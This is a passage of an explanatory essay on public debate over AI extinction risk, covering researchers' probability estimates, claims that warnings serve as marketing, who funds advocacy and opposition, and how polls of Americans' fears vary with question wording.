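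| | Hubinger's "more than 10%" | Christiano's "50%" | The survey's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave it? | One Anthropic employee, speaking for himself | One former OpenAI researcher | The median of 1,321 AI researchers |
| A probability of what? | AI killing all humans | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe |
| By when? | About September 2036 | Within ten years of powerful AI | No date given |
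| On what condition? | None stated | Someone builds powerful AI, and people try to avoid disaster | None stated |
| Chosen from which group? | Staff who publicly backed a colleague's viral warning | Well-known researchers who publish their estimates | Authors at leading AI venues, of whom about 15% replied |

You can usually settle the first four questions by following a link to the original statement. The group is harder to identify from a news story because reporters rarely mention the people they decided not to quote. If you have only one researcher's estimate of 50%, it helps to look up the results of a large survey of researchers on a similar question.

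## Is talk of extinction marketing, campaigning or sincere warning?

A reader who has traced an estimate of extinction risk to its source may still wonder how the speaker benefits from giving it. Executives who warn that their company's product could kill everyone also imply that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors who believe them may want a stake in the company.

Fear can protect large companies too. If politicians respond with licences and compulsory audits, a trillion-dollar company can afford them more easily than a startup. Executives may also find a future catastrophe easier to discuss than their data centres' electricity use. All of this could happen without anyone lying. A company might hire people who really are afraid of AI, then let them talk to reporters because their fear is good for business.

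When Sam Altman proposed that governments license AI companies, critics replied that this could give a handful of firms a de facto monopoly, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023). By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and many people suspected that the companies' warnings served their commercial interests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, who thinks the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Wonkette (2026) joked that people must treat all madness as legitimate so long as it makes share prices go up.

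Some of the best-known critics hold more complicated views. Timnit Gebru told Wired that the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate change and bosses who use AI as an excuse to fire workers. But in the same interview, which Salon quotes, she said the industry contains "true believers", like preachers announcing the end times. Emily Bender complained in 2023 that the real harms came from corporations and the people in them. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, by the technology journalist Bode (2026), mostly blames a press funded by advertising. Bode writes that Altman and Elon Musk "leveraged all the fear", but he thinks researchers' alarm about automated hacking is broadly authentic.

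Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the stock listings. According to International Business Times, she then pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. If many investors felt as she did, the warnings would discourage investment and so fail as marketing.

People debating extinction warnings tend to confuse three questions: whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they gain by saying it, and whether it is true. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but its founder may also sincerely worry about fires, and the danger is real.

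### Testing the marketing argument

The fear that AI could cause extinction is decades older than the companies that now sell AI, which is evidence against the view that talk of extinction is mainly marketing. The companies' own warnings also came before they sold shares to the public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could make it possible to create bioweapons within two to three years (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026. These dates can't rule out the possibility that a company's warnings were sincere at first and that it later found they helped its business.

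If the warnings were marketing, the people giving them should also have something to sell, but Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic without shares. The anonymous surveys of AI researchers are better evidence, because anonymous answers are no use as advertising. Many of those who answered in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, and most did not work at the companies now accused of marketing.

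Some people without shares still have something to promote. Authors sell books, nonprofits ask for donations, and a famous warning can make a career. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs an advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation. Wilcox (2026) adds in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion article for The Blaze, that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon the day after the resignation, and that the firm has also worked with people linked to Yudkowsky's institute. These details suggest that the resignation was partly a campaign, but not that Coxon was pretending, since people who believe they have an urgent message also look for professional help with publicity.

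Anthropic's share sale is harder to interpret. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion ten weeks after its head of alignment science put the chance of everyone dying at more than 10%. Nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each from their stock options, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). The warnings did not frighten investors away, but they may not have attracted any either, because investors had plenty of other reasons to want part of a leading AI company.

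The best evidence for the marketing argument is the document Anthropic wrote for those investors. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. In his September essay, Amodei had given this process as a main reason to slow down. So the company presented the same process to the public as a danger and to investors as an asset. Both descriptions could be honest, since a technology can be both dangerous and profitable.

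On regulation, the evidence partly supports the critics. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's small AI testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out to the Associated Press that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. Kokotajlo, who believes the danger is real, said all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

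In October someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill already before Congress. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and that the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like to become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

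The warnings also helped people argue for much harsher laws. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, promising a bill to pause AI development, argued that the very people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be taking a large risk by issuing warnings that could support such a bill.

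Finally, if fear sells AI, other companies should be using it too. Some have joined in. In late August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and over 100 other technology companies signed an open letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence, according to TheWrap. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train much of the world's AI, complained of excessive alarmism, and Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement. Firms with just as much to gain have evidently decided that a calmer message sells better. The claim that warning of doom is good marketing for the whole industry therefore looks weak. It is more plausible for Anthropic alone, because its reputation for safety distinguishes it from its rivals.

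You can infer little about a speaker's sincerity from their motive to warn. Suppose you think a chief executive is equally likely to believe in the danger or to be a cynic. Suppose also that 80% of believers would warn the public, and 90% of cynics would, because they expect to profit. Hearing a warning then raises the chance that the executive is a cynic from 50% to only about 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85). A sacrifice is more informative. If 40% of believers but only 10% of cynics would give up valuable shares, seeing someone do so lowers the chance of cynicism to 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25). These percentages are invented, but they show why an executive's warning has some value, though it deserves less trust than a warning from someone who gave up shares to leave.

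### Who pays for the warnings?

Much of the money behind warnings about AI comes from philanthropists, above all Coefficient Giving. Only some of its grants pay for persuasion, and the clearest example is its funding of journalism.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 in gifts from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of that total, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long worried about AI, provided another 8%. Fellows train for three months and then work at a news outlet for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review, according to the center's *Fellowship*.

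The centre has also begun to fund newsrooms directly. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would give out $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants went to two projects at the American public broadcaster NPR, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, gives the amounts as $480,000 and $250,000. The larger grant pays for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. It came three years after Roose's New York Times articles on the extinction statement and p(doom), so it cannot have influenced them. The centre more likely chose presenters whose work it already liked.

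Wilcox thinks these links deserve scrutiny because some of the donors have also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also invested early. These investments create a conflict of interest, but Wilcox doesn't name any story that a donor ordered, changed or stopped.

Donors could influence coverage without speaking to an editor. If they fund a fellowship that gives a newsroom another AI reporter, the newsroom will probably publish more about AI, and the people who apply may already find the subject alarming. Comparing fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat could show whether this affects coverage. For now the best testimony comes from Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who wrote that Tarbell's reporters were better prepared than most and often asked him critical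 questions. He was hardly neutral, since he was recommending a $10,000 donation to the centre at the time.

Politico raised a similar concern about government in October 2023, when it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Coefficient Giving to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These fellows may bring a donor's priorities into offices that have no other AI expert, or they may just answer the questions they are given. To tell which, you would need to know what the fellows advised and whether the offices would have acted differently without them.

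Safety groups also pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, for example, funds people who make videos and other content about the risks of AI. A sponsored video about extinction deserves the same caution as a sponsored video about using AI to plan family meals.

### Who pays for the opposition?

The industry's political money is easier to count because American super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, must disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections, including gifts to "dark money" groups that can hide their donors.

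That total covers both sides of a fight inside the industry. The super PAC Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had raised at least $50 million by early 2026 from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI firm Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Its rival Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic. These details come from Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Transformer has the same main funder as Tarbell, but it took its figures from election filings and from Google's and Meta's advertising records, which anyone can check.

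Little of this election money seems to pay for arguments about extinction, or even about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

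Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, tries to change what people think about AI. By spring 2026 it claimed over 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar per supporter. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

Build American AI also paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. Later, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. International Business Times' *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the suggested scripts had creators talk about the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Some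 creators refused. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not funded them, though Brockman had given his own money.

It is harder to establish who is behind the campaign against "doomers". In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that over 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to share articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most carried no label. The headline of Cybernews' article on the findings, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, dropped the "likely", although the article acknowledged that nobody had conclusively linked Nvidia to the campaigns.

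Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, connect Leading the Future to a set of fake accounts. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It posted ordinary jokes until October, then began arguing about AI with an account called "Jonathan Doomer", which had started posting about AI the same day. The timing is suspicious but doesn't by itself show who paid for the accounts. Johnston also founded the Midas Project, the watchdog behind Model Republic, and has publicly taken sides against an AI company.

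| Claim | What the public record shows | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Safety donors shape the news | They pay for reporters' training and placements and for some programmes | That a donor changed a story |
| The industry pays influencers to praise American AI | Build American AI's name on sponsored posts, and WIRED's interviews with creators | How many viewers it persuaded |
| The industry pays people to attack "doomers" | One labelled post, and links shared by over 80 accounts | Who paid for most of the posts |
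| A super PAC runs fake meme accounts | Suspicious timing | Who controls them |

### How safety advocates turned on Anthropic

In 2023 four of Anthropic's leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published another short text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.

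This repeats the marketing argument, but many of the people making it think the danger is real. Roman Yampolskiy, who considers doom almost certain, signed, as did Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, and David Krueger, who had helped shape the 2023 statement. They accuse Anthropic of profiting from a true warning without acting on it.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories also include AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, among them Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement under the name Beff Jezos. It was easier for such different people to sign because the text doesn't mention "extinction" or give any probability. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can still object to a company that seeks power in the name of safety. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statements of 2023 and 2025, are not among the 92 people named on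 the website.

The center also campaigned skilfully. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it wrote that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later the center's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described the statement as led by the center and reported more than 1,000 signatories. The timing meant that reporters covering the biggest share sale in history would have a critic to quote. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

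The evidence for the center's three main charges varies. The first is that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors while warning about it, and the company's filing supports this. The filing is public, although Tegmark said the company made this boast "in private". The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety policy. In February, it did drop its promise to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate, but the signatories' description of this as done "quietly" is less fair, since the press covered the change. The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills in California and New York, rests more on the center's word. The leaked federal draft is consistent with this charge but is a different bill.

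Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National's request for comment. In September, it had said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. As Wall Street opened for trading, Amodei said that avoiding the risks "depends on the choices made by the people building AI".

An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, had argued that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, came to a similar conclusion. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. But she objected that its policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the errors and misuse of present chatbots.

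Other safety advocates were gentler. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, some at substantial sacrifice. He considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and concludes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

### Can a warning be profitable and true?

Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction. He could be terrified of it and still be wrong, and if he had never believed a word about it, Yampolskiy's arguments and the survey answers would be no better or worse.

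*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of what the argument is about, motives aside. The study used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then compared opposing conclusions and picked out the premises that could not both be true. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

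The researchers make no claim about why anyone holds these views, and podcast guests may keep their real reasons to themselves. Still, the researchers found specific disagreements. Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta, and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what current AI can do. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and finding out who paid either man would not answer those questions.

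## How many people worry about AI ending humanity, and how far does the wording move the answer?

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the same event, but pollsters ask the public about AI and extinction in many different ways. In the autumn of 2026, they could truthfully have reported that anywhere from 17% to 73% of Americans feared for humanity, depending on the question and which answers they added together.

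Politico's poll began five days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives detailed results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, cover the following days. The table also includes YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which The Pulse of NH also ran.

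| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, and about people using it to harm others | Most worry about AI acting on its own, and even more about people using it |
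| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | Negative 39%, positive 11% |
| YouGov | Published in September | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published 21 October, adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk 33% |

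### Which answers count as fear?

Politico summed up its own poll by writing that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day", a line quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63% combines three answers, the most common of which was "moderate risk". Without that answer, the total is 37%. The phrase "one day" also sets no time limit.

If the 17% who chose "almost certain" meant it literally, one American adult in six is about as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance at 5%. Some of the 17% may only have been expressing dislike of AI, and others may expect the world to end with or without AI. In 2023, about half of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, from any cause.

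The word "concerned" causes a different problem. Since 2023 YouGov has asked people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". People could base their answers on how likely that is or on how terrible it would be, so the answers can't be converted into a p(doom). Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned, as Yoshua Bengio said he would be at 0.1%, and someone who puts it at 30% may have decided not to worry about it.

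Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with, because it is about whether future AI *could potentially threaten* human survival. The 73% result is poor evidence of a new panic, because a similar question got a similar response long before Coxon resigned. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed in August 2023 that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. In the same year, only 43–46% of adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI actually ending the human race.

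People also seem to worry more when a pollster names a particular threat. In a 2026 survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. In 2023, about 70% had been concerned about nuclear weapons, which are a technology, doing so. Opinion probably didn't change that much in three years. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made AI researchers more worried too.

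The answer options also affect the result. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of registered voters in early March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and that 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Fox did not offer "somewhat", which nearly half of the people counted as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll chose. On Fox's scale, they would have had to choose between "very" or "extremely" concerned and "not very" or "not at all" concerned.

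Wording also affects the answers to milder questions. In September, Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% had a favourable view, while half gave no opinion either way. In October, it found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% had a favourable view, with hardly anyone giving no opinion. Since the negative and favourable shares both rose sharply, the difference between the polls is weak evidence that attitudes changed within a month.

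The autumn polls on extinction agree much more closely if you count only the stronger answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned, while 37% in Politico's saw at least a significant risk and 33% in ABC's saw a high risk. Roughly a third of Americans seem to take the possibility seriously, and about another third say they are somewhat concerned or that the risk is moderate. This is only a rough guide, since the questions differ. YouGov's usual wording has also produced far fewer strong answers, with 15% to 19% "very concerned" in 2023 and 2024.

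### Afraid of the machine or of its owner?

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, autonomous AI agents harming humanity or humans using AI to harm humanity. 52% chose the humans and 33% chose the agents. CBS asked about each separately and also found more concern about humans using AI.

If 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and only 33% fear autonomous agents more, then at least 40% are concerned about survival without seeing runaway AI as the greater danger. Many of them may be thinking of a war, or of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. Such disasters count as doom under some definitions, but they aren't what Yudkowsky or Coxon was mainly warning about, so a campaigner who cites the 73% as support for their fears is claiming too much.

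Two days after Coxon's thread, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain more bluntly whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably give either answer.

### Did September's news change anyone's mind?

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was bad for society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. That rise could be noise. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin on the change is about 4 points (3 × √2 ≈ 4.2), so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

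Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question moved slightly the other way. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and in September 53% did. The share had changed more before that, rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, young adults most of all, had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it.

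Neither of these questions is about extinction. A person could have become terrified of superintelligence on 9 September and still have told Quinnipiac two weeks later that chatbots help with shopping. To measure the effect of that month's news, a pollster would have had to ask the same people the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's thread.

YouGov has the longest series on extinction itself. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article, and found 46% very or somewhat concerned about extinction. The share fell to 43% in November and 39% in YouGov (2024). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% by the start of December 2024. The share rose again in 2025, when a later YouGov survey found more people concerned than in March.

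That ten-point fall is too big to be sampling error, and it fits the lull in public attention after the Bletchley summit. If worry fades when news coverage does, the September 2026 polls may reflect a temporary high. But with so few readings, the match could be a coincidence.

The September polls support the conclusion that Americans were already uneasy about AI, most of them noticed the warnings, and their general opinion of the technology barely changed. How many of them newly came to believe in extinction is unknown. In a June poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, while 37% in Politico's poll saw at least a significant risk, but the difference in wording could account for the entire ten-point gap.

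### How the parties changed places

A flat national average can hide large shifts in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. The changes were larger among liberal Democrats, where the share rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, where it fell 14 points.

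Answers to YouGov's question about the end of humanity show half of this pattern. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals and had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. Pew had found liberals becoming more negative about AI by June, so much of the rise in YouGov's figure probably came before September too.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans had almost exactly swapped positions on a different question, whether AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were.

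The most likely reason is that people take cues from their party's leaders. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has backed fast AI development, and Democrats may have come to see AI as the project of a president and some billionaires they dislike. But none of these polls tested that explanation, and Republican concern had already fallen from 59% to 55% by 2024.

The apparent gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. The next table adds a late-September AP-NORC poll, with party figures from Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026), and an Economist/YouGov poll from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote, and YouGov grouped answers to its extinction question by ideology. The other results are grouped by party.

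| View | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
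| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described Politico's poll as showing little difference between the parties. That is true among people who are almost certain of doom, but less so among everyone else.

The gap ran the other way in the Fox poll, where Republicans were more worried than voters as a whole that AI would take control of humans (58% against 52%), and very conservative voters were the most worried group, at 63%. Fox asked in March, before Trump dismissed the September warnings as a conspiracy, which may explain part of the difference. The phrase "take control of humans" may also appeal to people who distrust authority, whereas a question about AI's "risks" may bring to mind regulation, which Democrats tend to like.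 That explanation is a guess, but the choice of question can evidently make either party look more worried.

### Do people who use AI worry more?

In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so the users were not simply more anxious people. The gap fits the idea that people learned to fear AI by seeing what it could do. In late 2024, concern was also higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49% compared with 36% overall.

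By 2026 the relationship between using AI and worrying about it seems to have weakened or reversed. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey from that spring in which heavy users of AI worried about it less. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about it.

Perhaps most people who used AI in 2023 were enthusiasts who had come across the extinction argument in their reading about it, while users in 2026 include people who only want help writing an email. The questions also differ, since Chapman and Rutgers didn't ask specifically about extinction. Either way, using AI doesn't reliably make people fear it.

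### A likely apocalypse that is nobody's top issue

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. The poll is the best evidence on how much the issue matters to voters, because it asked the same people about both extinction and their priorities. About 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The share who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two was 25%.

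That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two issues. They make up about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), while about 5% of everyone else ranked AI that high (4 ÷ 73). Given the rounding, the two groups may not differ at all. Extinction apparently had little to do with why that 6% of voters made AI a priority.

"Don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh. People limited to naming two issues can't add a third, and someone who can't pay for their medicine may reasonably put that first. Others may think there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. His main worry about AI was that self-driving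 trucks would take his job.

September's news didn't make AI the top issue for voters. Saad (2026) reported in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war mattered most to them. In April, 73% of Americans called the affordability of healthcare a very big problem for the country and 66% said the same of inflation, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Pollsters choose which issues to list, and AI is not among the 13 problems whose trends Pew charts there, so its rank that spring is unknown.

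In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey, people could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) all ranked above AI.

AI ranks much higher on lists of fears. In Chapman's survey, AI harming the political process was the third most common fear, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy was seventh. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. When Marketplace's reporter read out these results, the presenter summed them up as "AI destroying the world", though the AI fears the reporter had listed were all less severe than that.

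Americans also expect their government to act on a danger they don't rank first. People can want action on an issue that won't decide their vote. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

### Beyond American polls, and around the dinner table

Most of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing unease after the same week of warnings, but worry about AI's impact covers much more than extinction. The American figures can't be assumed to hold in other countries, particularly the party gaps, which may depend on who is president.

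Pollsters have also asked much more about what people fear than about what they discuss. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on the technology, asked 2,000 American adults where they got their information about AI. The main sources included social media, traditional news and science communicators. The answers show how the subject reaches a household, but not whether anyone there talks about it. The 69% who followed the slowdown story in September may or may not have discussed it with their families.

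## Does hearing about extinction crowd out other worries or move people to act?

Polls of how worried people are can't show how warnings about extinction affect the people who hear them. Some critics think such warnings make people neglect the harms AI does now. Some campaigners who fear extinction themselves think the warnings leave most people unmoved, and would rather talk about jobs and children.

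Critics claim that talk of AI extinction draws concern or resources away from present harms such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost privacy. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The clearest version of it is an editorial that the science journal Nature published in June 2023, within weeks of the one-sentence extinction statement. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

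According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, added a reason to expect distraction. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a few prominent warnings could shift a whole society's focus.

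The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered Nature with a rule from safety engineering. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers aimed to limit catastrophic failures to 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed engineers, who put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might kill everyone. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times higher than that limit.

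Price anticipates the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He answers people who think those probabilities are baseless much as Katja Grace does, by saying that nobody can avoid relying on rough estimates.

His argument is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but doing so can leave less for other dangers. If a committee has time for only one hearing on AI this spring, a hearing on extinction replaces one on deepfakes. Price would deal with both dangers together, because the same regulators will have to handle both. Experiments can test whether concern about one reduces concern about the other.

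### What the headlines did to 10,800 readers

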